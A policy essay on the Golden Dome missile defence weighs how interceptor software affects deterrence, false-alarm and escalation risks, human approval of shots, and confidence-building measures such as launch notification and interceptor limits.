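The argument about uncertainty is strongest for small attacks. Suppose an enemy wants to destroy one target as a threat and be 95% sure of success. If the defence fires one interceptor at each warhead, and each interceptor has a kill probability of 0.5, the enemy must send five warheads. If the kill probability is 0.9, it must send 29. An attack with 29 nuclear warheads is no longer a limited threat, and the enemy would have to expect a much larger response. Better software could therefore deter this kind of attack even if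 it did little against a full-scale one.

Critics mostly object that Russia and China can add warheads more easily than the United States can add interceptors. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) warns of an arms race without the promised protection. Payload's *Dems Warn Golden Dome Will Accelerate the Nuclear Arms Race* describes a study by three groups that work to prevent nuclear war. The study assumed the defence had an 80% success rate, which it called unrealistically optimistic, and still found that 132 American targets, home to 75 million people, would be exposed.

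Rivals may react even to a defence that doesn't work, because, as War on the Rocks argues, they respond to what it might do later as well as to what it can do now. A new missile takes years to develop, so a Russian planner has to prepare for the Golden Dome of 2035. Software that can improve quickly widens the range of possible defences the planner has to consider. On balance, Golden Dome could plausibly strengthen deterrence against North Korea and against small coercive attacks, while giving Russia and China further reason to expand their nuclear arsenals, whose size no treaty in force limits.

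### Is defensive fire low-risk?

Many mistaken interceptor launches are much less dangerous than firing a nuclear missile, because most interceptors carry no explosive warhead and one fired at a false threat may burn up or fall into the sea. A mistaken launch is more dangerous if rivals could misread it or if the interceptor hits something valuable.

An interceptor that can reach a warhead in space is a large rocket. If software in Alaska launched 20 of them on a false alarm, Russian radars could detect 20 rockets rising from American territory with no attack to explain them. Russia would soon be able to tell from their paths that they weren't heading for its cities. In a crisis, though, the first minutes might matter, especially if Russia had just lost contact with a warning satellite.

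Orbiting interceptors are a bigger worry. They could also destroy satellites, including ones in high orbits, according to War on the Rocks, so a rival that saw them fire might think an attack on its warning system had begun. A mistaken shot could hit a civilian rocket, possibly one carrying a crew. The Space Review argues that interceptors in orbit "may spark more escalation than deterrence".

Suppose countries make 300 space launches a year and the software mistakes one in 1,000 for an attack. An automatic system would fire at a peaceful rocket about every three years. If a person caught nine out of ten of these mistakes, the system would fire at one about every 33 years. No one has ever attacked the United States with an intercontinental missile, so every past alarm about one has been false. A crew should consider that record when judging a new alarm, although the chance of a real attack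 could change quickly during a war.

A boost-phase defence may leave no time for a person to check the decision to fire. War on the Rocks estimates that such a defence could fire with confidence no earlier than 75 seconds after launch, and that its interceptors would then have 45 to 75 seconds to reach most current missiles. A 30-second check would leave 15 to 45 seconds. Rivals could also shorten the burn time of their missiles to between 50 and 100 seconds. At the low end, the missile would finish burning before the defence could fire, and at the high end, designers would be under great pressure to remove every delay. Against such missiles, removing the human check would increase the risk of a mistaken shot and still might not stop the missile.

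Whether a defence should fire on an uncertain alarm depends partly on the chance that firing at a peaceful rocket would start a war, which nobody knows. Suppose a warhead would kill 500,000 people and the interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping it, so firing at a real attack saves 250,000 lives on average. Suppose also that firing at a peaceful rocket has a 0.1% chance of starting a war that kills 100 million, which is an average of 100,000 deaths. The defence should then fire if the chance of a real attack is above about 29%. If the chance of starting a war is 1% instead, that threshold rises to 80%. Engineers can't find the right threshold by testing the software, because the threshold depends on how a foreign government would react.

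The greatest danger may come from the rival's own weapons. A country that doubts it could retaliate has a reason to decide faster, and its mistakes would involve nuclear weapons rather than interceptors. China is reportedly considering whether to keep its long-range missiles on higher alert as standard practice, which would help them survive an attack but make an accidental launch more likely. A rival might also attack the defence early. War on the Rocks warns that Russia or China could decide to destroy orbiting interceptors before the United States had finished deploying them.

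### Measures that outsiders could check

Some of these measures would make a defence's kill probability matter less, and others would reduce the chance that a mistake leads to war, but none would reveal the kill probability.

| Measure | Outsiders could check | They couldn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Launch notification | Whether each rocket they detect matches a notice | What the rocket carries |
| Limits on interceptors | Silos, large radars and the number of satellites | What a satellite or a ship's launch tube contains, without inspections |
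| Declared tests of updates | Whether the test took place and the interceptor hit | Whether a miss was genuine, or the fielded version is the same |
| Incident channel | Whether someone answers at any hour | Whether the message is true |
| Human approval for some shots | Written rules, and crew training if the owner allows visits | The mode on any given day |

Launch notification is probably the easiest measure to extend. The United States and Russia already notify each other of certain launches, as do China and Russia, but the United States and China have no such agreement. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) describes a three-way agreement as one of the more feasible next steps, partly because China voluntarily announced long-range missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. Notices of space launches could also help a boost-phase defence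 to hold fire, but the software would need a way to check the notices, since an enemy could announce a satellite launch and fire a missile instead.

Launch notices also have to reach the radar operators. In January 1995 Russian operators detected a Norwegian research rocket and feared it was an American missile. Norway had announced the launch, but the operators hadn't received the message. Advance notice works for tests and space launches but not for defensive shots, which nobody can announce a day ahead.

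An incident channel lets states explain alarming military activity to each other. American and Russian risk reduction centres operate around the clock, and on 11 September 2001 they helped to reassure the Kremlin that the American alert wasn't aimed at Russia. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that China could set up a centre too. A message could arrive in time to explain interceptors that will be in flight for several minutes, but a boost-phase engagement would be over before anyone could send one. In that case, the channel could only help to prevent retaliation afterwards.

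A limit on interceptors is the most useful measure against secret software, even though it doesn't restrict the software itself. If each interceptor can hit only one warhead, 100 interceptors can't destroy more than 100 warheads, however good the program is. A rival that expected 300 warheads to survive a first strike would know that at least 200 would get through, so it could tolerate considerable uncertainty about the kill probability. The limit would lose this advantage if the defence relied on lasers, which have no fixed number of shots. Guetlein includes "directed energy" in Golden Dome's second stage, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

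Washington is also least likely to accept this measure, because it conflicts with the order to defend against every kind of attack. A ban on interceptors in orbit faces a further obstacle. China and Russia have long promoted a treaty against weapons in space, but the United States objects that nobody could verify it effectively and that it wouldn't properly cover weapons fired at satellites from the ground, according to Common Dreams' *Accusing China of Weapon Test, Trump Pentagon Marks Outer Space* (2026). Both objections have some merit. In 2026 the United States acknowledged having weapons in orbit, and China reportedly tested one there, so each side now also has something to give up.

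Limits on offensive weapons would be easier to agree on but wouldn't remove the fear of a first strike. Kimball proposes that five nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces and add no warheads to existing missiles. The European Council on Foreign Relations mentions a voluntary cap of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China could accept because its forces are unlikely to grow that large, but warns that the agreement could become unstable without formal verification. A freeze would also be hard to maintain if Golden Dome kept growing. Russia linked offensive limits to missile defence in its offer on New START, and a future agreement would probably have to cover both, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972.

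Declared tests would be a modest addition. A country could announce a major update, invite observers and publish the number of hits. Because a miss proves so little, the test would do more to impress a rival than to reassure it. Tests might still help show that a defence doesn't fire at something, such as a civilian rocket on an announced path, because the country would want to succeed and observers could see the result.

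Human approval would be most valuable for shots that another nuclear power could mistake for an attack. A country could require it for any shot by an orbiting interceptor or at a rocket rising from Russia or China, while letting ship guns and defences against short-range rockets fire automatically. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) proposes a similar division for military AI generally, with a human in the loop for decisions that commit a country to a course of action and more authority for machines where speed matters and the risk of escalation is lower.

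For a boost-phase defence, a rule requiring approval means either buying many more interceptors or accepting that some missiles will get past. A rival couldn't verify that a country was following the rule and might not believe it. But the country would still make fewer dangerous mistakes, so it could adopt the rule without waiting for a treaty.
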